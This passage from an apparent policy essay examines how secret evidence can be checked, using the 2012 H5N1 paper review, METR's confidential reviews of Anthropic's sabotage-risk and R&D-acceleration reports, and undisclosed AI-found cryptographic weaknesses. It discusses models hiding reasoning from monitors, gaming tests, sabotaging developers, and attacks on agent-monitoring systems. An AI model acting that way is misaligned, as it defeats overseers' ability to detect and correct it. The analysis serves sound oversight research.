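The advocate's best opportunity to gather information is before she reads the AI's reasons, while she can still talk to the scientists. She should collect their notebooks, failed experiments, unpublished results and their own list of what could go wrong, even if none of it seems relevant. After reading the reasons, she could look up an answer without asking the scientists a question that revealed the method. This would also have worked in 2022 if the advocates had copied all De Simone's notes and recordings before they read MI5's evidence.

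She would also need the system's records, including the version of the model that gave the advice. MI5 treated the absence of a note as proof that nothing unusual had happened. The ministry can avoid this by recording every exchange automatically and keeping its own copy, so that neither the AI nor its developer controls which records are kept.

Second-hand explanations need particular care. Witness A had not taken part in the calls he described. Carr and colleagues said that such a statement should name the person who supplied the information, give that person's degree of confidence, confirm that they have read and approved the wording, and record whether anyone tested the account. An engineer who explains what an AI "was thinking" also gives a second-hand account, as does a second model that summarises the first one's reasoning. The advocate should ask for the original text of the reasoning,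 though even that may omit what influenced the AI's advice.

Ahmad and Lewis could only question MI5 and wait for answers, but an advocate in an AI case could also rerun the system on altered files, if the ministry's contract with the developer allowed it.

A second AI system might act as the advocate. A human advocate has to stop talking to her client once she has seen the secret evidence, because she cannot forget it. With an AI advocate, the ministry could let one copy read the dangerous reasons on an isolated machine while another copy, which had not seen them, went on interviewing the scientists. The first copy could search everything the second had collected without sending anything back. But the first copy could not ask a follow-up question without revealing something about the method, and if the advocate came from the same developer as the original system, it might share the mistake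 it was supposed to find.

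## Scientists asked to judge a dangerous paper: bird flu research in 2011 and 2012

The ministry might ask a virologist to read its AI system's reasons, and real experts have been given a similar task. In late 2011 the American government asked a board of experts whether two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish. The members could read both papers in full, and many could judge the science themselves. In November they agreed unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. Four months later, after reading revised versions, they voted unanimously to publish one and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

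### What the two teams had found

The H5N1 strain of influenza spreads quickly among birds but rarely infects people. Nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died, though doctors may have missed milder cases. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in many flu experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

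The results suggested that H5N1 might one day evolve into a pandemic strain in nature. Health officials could use the details to look for similar changes in wild viruses, but a hostile reader could try to use them to make such a strain. In Bostrom's terms, the papers contained an idea hazard, the news that such a virus was possible, and a data hazard, the details of how to make one.

### A board that could only advise

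The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) consists of outside experts who advise the government on legitimate research that others could misuse. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to block an article or demand changes. It also became involved very late. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* that the case began when White House security staff saw manuscripts that were already on their way to publication.

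Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that packages began reaching eight board members on 12 October, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined in, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers. In all, nearly fifty people took part, far more than the two or three readers the ministry might allow.

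*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), a statement by the board's acting chairman, reports that all the voting members opposed full publication but split over whether to allow a redacted version. Those in favour of redaction won. The board explained its advice in an article in *Science*, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It wanted the journals to print the main result, so that governments could prepare, but to leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

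The government accepted this advice in December and passed it to the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, which agreed to wait. It also promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

### The meeting in Geneva

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. Epstein records that it lasted a year. The ministry's two-week pause could also last longer than planned, especially if nobody had chosen a reviewer before it began.

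In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They preferred that the papers be published in full after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. They rejected redaction for these two papers. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed.

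This is a strong argument against redaction, because the people best able to use the details would have the least trouble reconstructing them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that some people may be able to follow a published method without being able to devise it. Redaction would have been useful mainly against them, and nobody knew how many there were.

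The Geneva group was not neutral. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the NIH institute that had paid for their work. The group also included people from countries where H5N1 was circulating, who had the most to lose if their laboratories never received the details.

### Why nobody could deliver the missing details

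American policy made it hard to share the details with only some people. A 1985 presidential directive lets scientists publish basic research freely unless the government classifies it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that this left "nothing in between" open publication and classification unless officials invoked export controls. Classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the teams had done it in unclassified laboratories, one of them in another country.

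Export controls would have kept the details from many of the people who needed them. American law generally exempts basic research that scientists publish openly, but if they withhold part of it, they may need a licence to share that part with a foreigner. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* notes that this applies even to a conversation. The rule also covers foreign scientists working in the United States. The researchers could have published the full details without a licence, but might have needed one to share them privately with a health official in Indonesia.

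If a federal agency had kept the unclassified details so that it could hand them out, freedom of information law might have required it to release them to anyone who asked.

Even without these laws, somebody would have had to store the details, decide who qualified, and punish anyone who passed them on. The board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Countries also send flu samples to foreign laboratories under a WHO agreement that promises them a share of the benefits, and they might stop if they could not see the results.

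The Congressional Research Service thought the government could overcome these obstacles with enough money, since it already vets scientists who handle dangerous microbes. The ministry's task is also much easier than the board's was, because the ministry needs to show its AI's reasons to a few people in one country, while the board wanted to reach flu laboratories around the world without letting the method spread further.

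### The March reversal

The researchers revised their papers after the Geneva meeting, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time its members could question the researchers in person, and Fouchier took questions for more than two hours. The board also heard unpublished data on how the virus was changing in the wild, and a classified security briefing.

Everyone voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, partly because his team had worked with a less virulent virus. Twelve of the 18 voting members supported publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some scientific points. The other six opposed it. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out their reasons.

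| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's revised paper? | It did not appear so, because his viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because his viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would the details help officials watch for a pandemic? | They might, and they might also help in choosing vaccines | Not soon, and they might distract officials from more important mutations |
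| What would secrecy cost? | It could damage the cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to come quickly |

Both groups still wanted a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. But by March the government had no way to do this, so withholding the details would have meant withholding them from health officials too. The twelve therefore faced a different question from the one the board had considered in November, and they were also reading different papers.

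The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. The Dutch government had invoked European export rules over Fouchier's paper, but granted him an export licence that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature* had commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors said that in future they would not redact papers or restrict who could read them. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing sensitive details with people who needed them.

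### Complaints about the second review

Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH that officials had planned the March meeting to get the result they wanted. His letter leaked almost immediately. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) summarises the letter, though Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

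He complained that the experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat did similar research. Nobody directly fighting H5N1 had spoken about whether the details would help. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it ignored careless or rogue scientists. He did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive, but thought officials had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation.

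Amy Patterson of NIH rejected these criticisms point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from him. She also wrote that officials from the WHO and the agriculture department had represented the people who monitor and control H5N1, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. He said he had tried to get other flu experts invited, but she said NIH had received no names from him.

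Keim accepted some of the criticism at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security* (2012). He agreed that the main speakers had an interest in publication, but thought that experienced scientists could allow for this when they questioned other scientists. The briefing by intelligence officials was harder to judge because its evidence was too secret for the board to see. The officials said that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse and that secrecy would do serious political harm. Members had to take this "on faith", and Keim believed the briefing greatly affected their votes.

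The board could examine every detail of the virology, but it received only a conclusion about the risk of misuse, with the reasons withheld. The ministry's virologist could be in the same position if the AI's warning depended partly on a claim outside biology, such as a claim that terrorists were looking for this method. She should report the claims she has checked separately from those she has only heard.

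Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, objected to NIH's role. The head of the NIH institute that had funded both studies was a non-voting member of the board and took part in its debate. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, could call its own meetings, and limited the role of any agency that had funded the research under review. The health ministry has the same conflict of interest, because it funds the work its AI recommends stopping. If the warning is right, the ministry has been funding something dangerous, so it should probably let another department choose the reviewer.

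Secrecy made the board's work harder to defend. Ehrlich says that inaccurate leaks and press reports damaged the board's reputation, and members could not correct them without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Osterholm's letter mentioned a result that Fouchier had described at the closed meeting but left out of his paper. A reviewer who wants to complain about the procedure needs a secure way to do so, because the complaint itself can reveal part of the secret.

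### What a split among experts means for an official

Eighteen well-informed people read Fouchier's paper and questioned him, but still disagreed about whether the danger was real. An expert who read the AI's reasons might likewise not be able to tell the ministry's officials whether sharing them would be dangerous.

Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the evidence. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, told the Senate committee that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who opposed publication, replied that the virus did kill ferrets when researchers put it into their windpipes, as the natural strain does. Both statements could be true, and neither shows what the virus would do to people. The teams had used few ferrets, and nobody could run the experiment on humans, so reading the papers more carefully would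 not have settled that question.

People can also agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do. Inglesby pointed out that seasonal flu infects as many as a billion people a year. If H5N1 spread that widely and killed 0.6% of those it infected, a hundredth of its recorded death rate, six million people would die. By the rule for deciding under uncertainty, even a small chance that publication would cause this could justify secrecy. But the majority feared that secrecy would leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic, which could kill as many people. Since either choice could lead to catastrophe, the official can't decide by the size of the disaster alone and has to compare the two probabilities.

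A vote to publish or withhold combines a judgement about the facts with one about how much risk to accept. The ministry would learn more by asking each reviewer how likely the method is to work, how many people could carry it out, and how much the research might help. Officials could then decide how much risk to accept, since they will have to answer for the decision.

The number of reviewers also matters. If the government had asked one of the 18 members at random, the chance of being advised that Fouchier's paper should stay unpublished would have been one in three. If it had asked three at random, the chance that most of them would say so would still have been about one in four. These figures show how much the advice would have depended on who gave it. They are not error rates, because nobody knows which side was right. A larger panel makes the result less arbitrary, but it also makes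 the method harder to keep secret because more people see it.

Agreement among experts can also mislead. In November every voting member opposed full publication, so an official who consulted them only then would have thought the question was settled. No misuse of the papers seems to have come to light since 2012. That fits the majority's view, but it would also be likely if the minority was right about a small chance of disaster.

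### Checking the research before it begins

Both sides agreed that the review had come too late. By October 2011 the viruses existed, and editors and other scientists had read about them. In a March 2012 policy, the government told agencies to look for dangerous projects before funding them and while they were under way. Fauci's institute checked 381 outside grants and contracts and found ten that needed special attention, seven of them on influenza.

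Epstein traces the rules that followed, including a funding pause in 2014 and a broader policy in May 2024. These applied only to government-funded research. He criticises the 2024 policy for dropping an earlier principle that scientists should not build a pandemic virus that nature would be very unlikely to produce. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, a deadline the office missed.

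The ministry's AI raises the alarm at a better time than the White House did in 2011, because the scientists have planned their experiments but not yet run them. They could still change the design, use a weaker microbe or drop one step, which would leave the ministry with much less to keep secret.

### A channel for dangerous details

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper under an arrangement much like the one the board had asked for. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues had studied the software that companies use to check orders for synthetic DNA. The software looks for sequences that resemble those of known toxins and viruses. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar and often passed the check, though they did not make the proteins to test whether they worked. They told the companies and helped them improve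 the software before publishing. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

The full data and some of the code could have helped someone evade the checks, so the team left them out of the public paper and deposited them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Researchers who want access must explain who they are, where they work and what they need the material for. Experts at IBBIS decide whether the person and the purpose are legitimate, and successful applicants must sign an agreement that limits what they may do with the material. It is divided into several tiers by how dangerous it is, so someone who needs only a summary does not receive the code. IBBIS can also release material that is no longer dangerous, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over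 if IBBIS closes.

This system answers several of the questions that the government could not answer in 2012, including who stores the details and who may see them. It was also an easier case than the bird flu research, because the main users are companies and researchers who want to improve the checks, and no country had supplied samples in return for a share of the results. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied or how many IBBIS has refused, so it is too early to say how well the system works. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends similar platforms for other high-risk data, with records of who has used them.

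The ministry could use a body like IBBIS to hold its AI's reasons and control who reads them. However, IBBIS judges the applicants, and the authors first judged their own material to be dangerous. In the ministry's case, the AI would make that judgement, and a reviewer would still have to check it.

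## An outside evaluator that saw the evidence and could not publish it: METR and Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, has done this kind of checking at Anthropic. Since 2025 its staff have read confidential evidence behind Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and have then told the public whether they agree with the conclusions. This case differs from the health ministry's because Anthropic decided what to leave out of documents about its models, and no AI model claimed that its reasons were too dangerous to share. It is still relevant because the ministry would probably have to go through its AI adviser's developer to see anything, and the developer would have its own reasons for withholding information.

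### The first review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Customers can't check much of this because a lot of the evidence is about how Anthropic trained the model.

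According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team of evaluators had the full draft from 20 August, along with Anthropic's proposed cuts and the replacement text. They could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and they also read a draft critique by another Anthropic team.

Early on, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could notice the error.

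At least one of Anthropic's answers was too confident. Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, as in Google's accidental training run. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. MI5, by contrast, had answered the special advocates' follow-up questions by repeating its account with more confidence.

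METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It completed only one such interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review, so the result depended considerably on Anthropic's good faith.

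The evaluators agreed that the risk was low. Their main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals more or less by instinct, without reasoning that a monitor could read. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before METR published it, and asked for no changes.

Before buying an AI adviser, a ministry could send the developer a similar checklist. The ministry might ask whether training had penalised the system for writing about outbreaks, and whether reviewers would get the original reasoning or a summary.

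### Four tests for a redacted passage

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR compared the two versions of the report using four tests. It used the same tests again in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, about Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Relatively little, mostly details of training, data filtering and internal research | Five passages |
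| Justification: do the stated reasons fit? | Yes, the passages concerned misuse or commercially sensitive information | Yes for four passages, but the label on the fifth was incomplete |
| Balance: do the company's interests justify the loss of transparency? | Yes | Broadly yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: does METR's assessment depend on the missing text? | Only on estimates of computing power and details of how the models differed | Not to any large extent |

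The materiality test is most useful if you will never see the redacted passage. It produces a materiality statement, in which a reviewer tells the public whether its conclusions depend on redacted material. METR had made one earlier in 2025 for a report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the evaluators had redacted from the report, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it had affected their conclusions.

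In October 2025, METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the material details, but recommended that it summarise what they were about. Readers then learned from the published report that METR had received the details. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers could not have known whether the unmarked pages were complete.

Anthropic said it had made four of the March redactions to protect intellectual property and the fifth for "public safety reasons". METR did not object to the fifth redaction but would have labelled it "public safety and operational security reasons". Anthropic's label suggests that only the public needed protection. No one could have corrected that label without reading the passage, and METR's wording implies that the passage also bore on how Anthropic protects its own operations.

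The ministry's virologist could write a materiality statement for the scientists whose laboratory might close. If she said that her conclusion rested on published experiments, they could argue with it. If she said that it rested on a passage they could not read, they would know they needed someone else to challenge that passage. The statement would reveal a little to a hostile reader, who would learn whether the published papers were enough to support her conclusion.

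### Evidence that was never in the report

Those tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not to evidence it never included. For the March review, METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed its mind. For example, it had worried that some training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but it softened its objection after Anthropic sent further results from an automated scan of the tasks. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these were no worse than the rest.

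In another answer, Anthropic revealed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably less capable than the company had reported. None of this was in the risk report. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR indicated where private answers had shaped its opinion, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have published them.

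By May 2026 METR had no redactions to test, and Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any particular one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. That argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the models, but the public got only summaries of these. METR again did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. The report would have seemed more open than the last one to anyone who only counted redactions.

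METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. For example, Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Officials should let their virologist give the same kind of answer. If she can only approve or reject an AI's warning, she can't tell them when the warning is correct but its stated reason is poor.

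### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's access then grew. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members could use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

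By then METR had nearly finished a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities may arrive before overseers expect them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

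In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. The evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the company's unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, this composite had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

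METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By the simplest arithmetic, if the rate of improvement doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up as much as individual work does, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

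In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Brinsa quotes METR admitting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

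Earlier materiality statements were mostly reassurances about the missing text, but this one was an acknowledgment that the conclusions depended on it. That is useful to know, but readers still can't form their own view of the evidence, and another qualified person who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not agree unanimously. The members of the bird flu board also disagreed, splitting 12 to 6 after they had all read the same paper.

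Readers who see only a headline number also tend to miss its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator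 implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence fairly reported Anthropic's best estimate but left out the doubt. No redaction mark showed the omission, so only someone who had read both versions could notice it. Jonathan Jones's open report on MI5 had a similar defect.

The omission probably mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

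Admitting this doubt in August seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work when the sentence became public in November, so the company presumably did not consider it very sensitive by then. The ministry could keep a record of such cases. If a developer often releases information a few months after calling it too sensitive to share, officials should trust its next claim less.

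### Danger or competition?

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been worried about danger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. If the redacted pages showed how to speed that process up, publishing them could help every laboratory that read them build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic could equally have been protecting its business, since a rival that learned how to go faster might take Anthropic's customers.

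Brinsa describes a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

An outsider can learn almost nothing about the company's motive from the redactions, because a company that cared only about profit would redact much the same text as one that cared only about safety. The same readers would hurt the company's business and endanger the public by using the same pages in the same way. In many other disputes over secrecy, an outsider can tell these motives apart by asking who would be hurt, since a recipe for an outbreak endangers everyone while a leaked price list hurts only the seller.

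Other behaviour might reveal more about whether a company truly fears acceleration. Such a company would accept some disadvantage to slow itself down, and Anthropic says it has begun taking voluntary steps to do so. It should also be more willing to show the pages to people who do not build AI, such as legislators, because they could not use them to train a model. It could also say why each page worries it. In March 2026 Anthropic labelled each of its five redactions separately, and METR could check the labels one by one. The ministry should insist on separate labels too. The developer of its AI may have one paragraph that describes a route to an outbreak and ten that describe how it trains its models, and it would have an incentive to call all eleven dangerous.

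### Trusting an evaluator instead of reading the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators who are experts, hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

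METR's record gives this case some support. METR got Anthropic to correct an answer in 2025, rejected one of Anthropic's arguments in May 2026 and criticised the company's August wording in November, and the public could read about all three. Anthropic increased METR's access, whereas a company that wanted only praise would have cut it or chosen another evaluator by now.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not her employer, thinks people are asking evaluators to verify and audit too soon. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to game the test. She concludes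 that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

This seems right about most of what METR does. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that thousands of other accountants could apply, but METR has had to work out its methods as it goes. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much its results can depend on choices that other researchers might want to dispute, and could if they had the data.

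Cotra's argument is much weaker for information that can be used as a weapon. Publishing the ministry's outbreak method might well improve the debate about whether the method works, but it could also kill people. The ministry could still publish plenty of other evidence about its adviser, such as how often the adviser had raised false alarms in tests, and it should not withhold that evidence just because the method is secret.

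A sceptic could also deny that METR is independent, because it can't do these studies without Anthropic's permission. As Brinsa puts it, METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Evaluators who hope to be let in again next year have a reason to be tactful. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, though, since it takes no payment and, according to its *Updates*, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. There is no sign that METR has held back to keep its access, but outsiders could hardly detect it if it had.

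Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. But each company received a private report and could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR would publish.

METR has no official authority either. The Justice Department's Inspector General could examine a million documents about the Carter Page applications because overseeing the FBI was his job. METR is a private organisation that Anthropic invited in, and the company does not have to act on METR's findings.

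An invited evaluator can at least produce some evidence of its own. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A successful attack reveals a weakness without anyone having to trust the company's description of its defences. The November study contained no such test, so it depended more on what Anthropic chose to provide. This is a good reason to let the ministry's reviewers run the AI system themselves as well as read about it.

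### The House of Commons asks for the missing pages

Some British legislators were unwilling to take METR's word for it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had begun an inquiry into AI on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (see the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, asking for the unredacted METR report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, 2026).

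Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious, but could not give the committee the redacted information because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one explanation for all the redactions. White also wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

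Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic had not publicly answered by 5 December.

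The new request is harder to refuse because Anthropic's stated worry is that other developers will learn something useful, and the committee does not develop AI. The remaining objection is the real risk of a leak. The committee is not set up to keep secrets as the US Senate's cleared intelligence committee is, and even an evaluator that regularly handles confidential material can come close to losing it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it used for public AI models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information either time, but it described both incidents as near-misses.

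Anthropic could reduce the risk of helping other developers by letting a few committee members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room, without giving them a copy. They would still need enough time and someone who could explain what a benchmark trend does and does not show. If Anthropic refused even this arrangement, the committee would have good reason to doubt that fear of helping other developers was its only reason.

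## Checking a secret finding without learning it: AI and weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the day after it turned down the House of Commons committee, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public.

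The case for secrecy is strong here because cryptography protects bank logins, private calls and power grids, and criminals could use a published attack before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. As with METR's report, people, not an AI model, decided what to withhold. But this secret is mathematical, and cryptographers can prove some mathematical claims without revealing how they know them. The health ministry might be able to use some of these methods.

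### Who checked the claim

The companies told the American government first. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance instructed them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards.

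Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed the claim the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms. He said the NCSC had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but he apparently did not say how anyone had checked it. The NCSC's statement gives the public a second opinion only if British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves. Otherwise the agency may have just repeated the American assessment, which is the problem that worried the judges in *Parhat*.

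The public has a little evidence of its own. Two rival companies made the claim together, and both promised to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than planned. Moving early is expensive, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies' public websites have switched. But the companies would do the same if they had sincerely overestimated the weaknesses.

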